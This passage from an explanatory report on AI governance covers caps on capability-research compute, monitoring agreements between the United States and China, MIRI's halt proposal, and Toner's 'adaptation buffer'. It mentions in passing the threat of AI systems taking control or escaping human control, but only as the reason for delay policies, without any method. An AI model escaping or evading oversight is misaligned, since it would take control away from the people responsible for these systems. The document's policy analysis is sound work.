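5. It then moves compute from capability research to other uses.

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. The category includes experiments, preparing data, training better models and running AI agents that help with these tasks. It also includes the compute for answering customers if the company later trains on the answers. They illustrate the change with an invented company:

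| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer answers later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean propose a 15% limit for capability work. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors so quickly that progress becomes extremely fast. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, so governments should use the time to agree on something more durable.

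Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. In the example, the company starts with 66% of its compute going to capability work, so a cap of 15% cuts the amount by a factor of 4.4. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found the growth rate in the title. If a company's total compute grows at that rate, 15% of the total will equal the original 66% after

ln 4.4 / ln 4 ≈ 1.07 years,

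or about 13 months. The cap therefore works like a delay. Research compute drops, then grows as fast as before from a lower level. The delay could be shorter if serving more customers brings in money for more chips.

A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would not wear off in this way. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (felipecalerof) proposes a hard cap of this kind for dangers that could appear suddenly. Below the cap, a tax that rises with the amount of compute used would address dangers that grow gradually. A separate limit on single training runs would serve as a backup. Better algorithms would still weaken all of these limits over time.

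Voluntary disclosure has already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Disclosure is useful even without a cap, because a company that slows down is unlikely to persuade its competitors to do the same unless they can check that it has slowed down.

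### How much compute contributed to faster research

A cap on research compute makes sense only if that compute matters. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, which might suggest that chips had little to do with it. Tadepalli argues that much of this effect really came from compute. The calculation uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which resembles Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight than compute:

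progress in methods ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45.

As before, L is research labour, from people or AI, and C is R&D compute.

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. But the researchers then have many more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more compute. If it also quadruples its compute, progress becomes four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

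The result depends on the assumption that Anthropic increased its R&D compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. This would be the best choice if each extra unit of compute cost the same. In practice the price may rise, since a company that needs chips quickly must outbid others or take them from its customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, AI's share would rise to 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. That would be a steep increase, but nobody outside the company can rule it out.

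You's figure of fourfold growth in spending is consistent with Tadepalli's assumption, but it covers all of Anthropic's compute, not just research. An audited history of the company's R&D compute would settle much of the question.

The same equation can be used to estimate the effect of a 15% cap. If R&D compute falls by a factor of 4.4 and labour stays the same, progress in methods falls to (1/4.4)^0.45, or about half its former speed. The cap's supporters worry most about a situation in which AI agents do most of the research. In that case the cap would also limit labour, because running those agents counts as capability work, and progress could fall to about a quarter of its former speed.

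*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about slower growth. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. As a partial test, the researchers compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that task length rose steadily with training compute in both. They did not test R&D compute, so the evidence for limiting it is still mostly theoretical.

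### What international agreements assume about small holders

A country that limits its own developers may fear that others will overtake it. Two proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to solve this with an agreement led by the United States and China, but differ in how they would deal with countries and companies with little compute.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a recommended scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all of them could check what the others were doing. According to a summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1%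 to the cost of each new data centre. For a site like Amazon's in Indiana, which cost about $35 billion, that is $35 million to $350 million.

The plan is also meant to make the agreement safe to leave. Each side could put new data centres in third countries, or give its rival a way to shut them down. If the agreement collapsed, the new compute could then be destroyed without starting a war.

Plan A assumes that a secret project with few chips would stay behind, because the declared projects would keep advancing, though more slowly and in the open. But about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so the remaining 1% would be 160,000, more than the largest AI data centre in the world had in September 2024. Those chips have many owners, so no single project could easily use them all, but a secret project would need fewer each year as methods improve.

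The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants to stop its development until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes limiting the size of training runs and banning dangerous research, while keeping today's safe applications available. It includes draft treaty text and a plan for introducing the agreement in stages. Under the proposal, the halt could last for decades.

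Small holders are a bigger problem for a halt than for a slowdown, because the frontier would no longer move away from them. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a project with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could reach the old frontier in

ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

An agreement that lasts for decades must therefore also stop methods from improving, which is why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. Research is harder to restrict because, as Sastry and colleagues noted, ideas are easy to copy.

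Some critics object that countries outside the agreement could build superintelligence anyway. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that not every country has to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. This is plausible while TSMC and ASML have no real rivals, but it would become much less plausible if a country with its own chip industry, most likely China, stayed out. MIRI's proposal, like Plan A, therefore depends on China's agreement.

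### If another country releases the model

Lambert has raised a similar objection to national limits on open-weight models. If one country forbids a model, developers in another can release an equivalent that anyone can download. Chinese companies published most of the leading open-weight models of 2026, and an American ban would not have stopped them.

Lifland and colleagues argue that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distil from and fewer new algorithms to steal. The evidence on distillation supports the first reason, since a follower can benefit from distillation only if it has a stronger model to distil from.

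Limits on American companies' research would take time to slow Chinese developers and would not stop them. If American companies stopped improving their models today, Chinese developers could continue to learn from the existing ones. At their recent pace they would catch up within months, and after that they would lead but progress more slowly. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an international agreement to replace national limits as early as possible. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict export controls make the related argument that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. On that view, a government that limits its own companies' research also needs export controls or a treaty.

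### The danger of concentrated power

Oversight is easier when a few companies own most of the compute, but those companies may become too powerful. Sastry and colleagues warned that companies could try to use government controls for their own benefit, and that a government with authority over compute could use it to suppress dissent. Some technical controls have the same problem. For instance, if several parties each held part of the permission needed to start a very large training run, no single developer could act alone, but any party with a veto could block useful work.

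As safeguards, they recommended that controls apply only to industrial quantities of AI chips, not ordinary computers. They also recommended that governments use these controls only when acting after the harm would be too late, follow fair procedures and regularly review which technology they control.

Efficiency gains make the first of these safeguards difficult to keep. Toner compares the problem to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by tracking large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would become more intrusive and less effective in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear controls, which could rely on a real physical bottleneck,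 took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

These objections are strongest against permanent controls on small amounts of compute, and weaker against controls on the largest clusters because those controls affect few people. Governments can also keep such controls workable without protecting today's AI companies. A rule that applies to chip factories would still work if a hundred companies owned the chips, though inspections would take more effort.

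Rules that covered only the leading AI developers would miss a lot of compute, though these developers' share of it is likely to rise. If global chip production came to limit their growth, as Epoch AI thinks it might, controlling production would affect the frontier more directly, and the concentration of power would be worse.

### Using the delay to prepare

If controls can only delay the spread of a capability, their value depends on what people do with the extra time. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a clear warning of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

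For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of power grids and other essential services improve their security, building the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological weapons, Toner's suggestions include checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these only as illustrations.

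Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already made a more general case for this approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems exist and who has them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent, so it does not depend on anyone's share of the world's chips.

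AISI estimates that the buffer in cybersecurity has been roughly four to seven months. A software company can fix many faults in that time, but a hospital or water company may need years to replace old equipment. The buffer for private use on a home computer is longer, up to about a year.

Governments can lengthen the buffer at either end. Limited controls on chips and model releases can postpone wide availability, by about three months for each doubling of the compute gap if the earlier formula is right. Better forecasts can start the buffer sooner. For example, OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was close to giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough warning to start preparing without waiting for proof that a model could give such help.

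Toner accepts that this strategy could fail if several dangers arrive at once or if defences take too long to build. It also offers much less protection against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long adapted to criminals using dangerous tools but have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Toner thinks export controls and limits on very large clusters may still be useful against such systems, because the danger comes first from the newest models, which still need the most compute.
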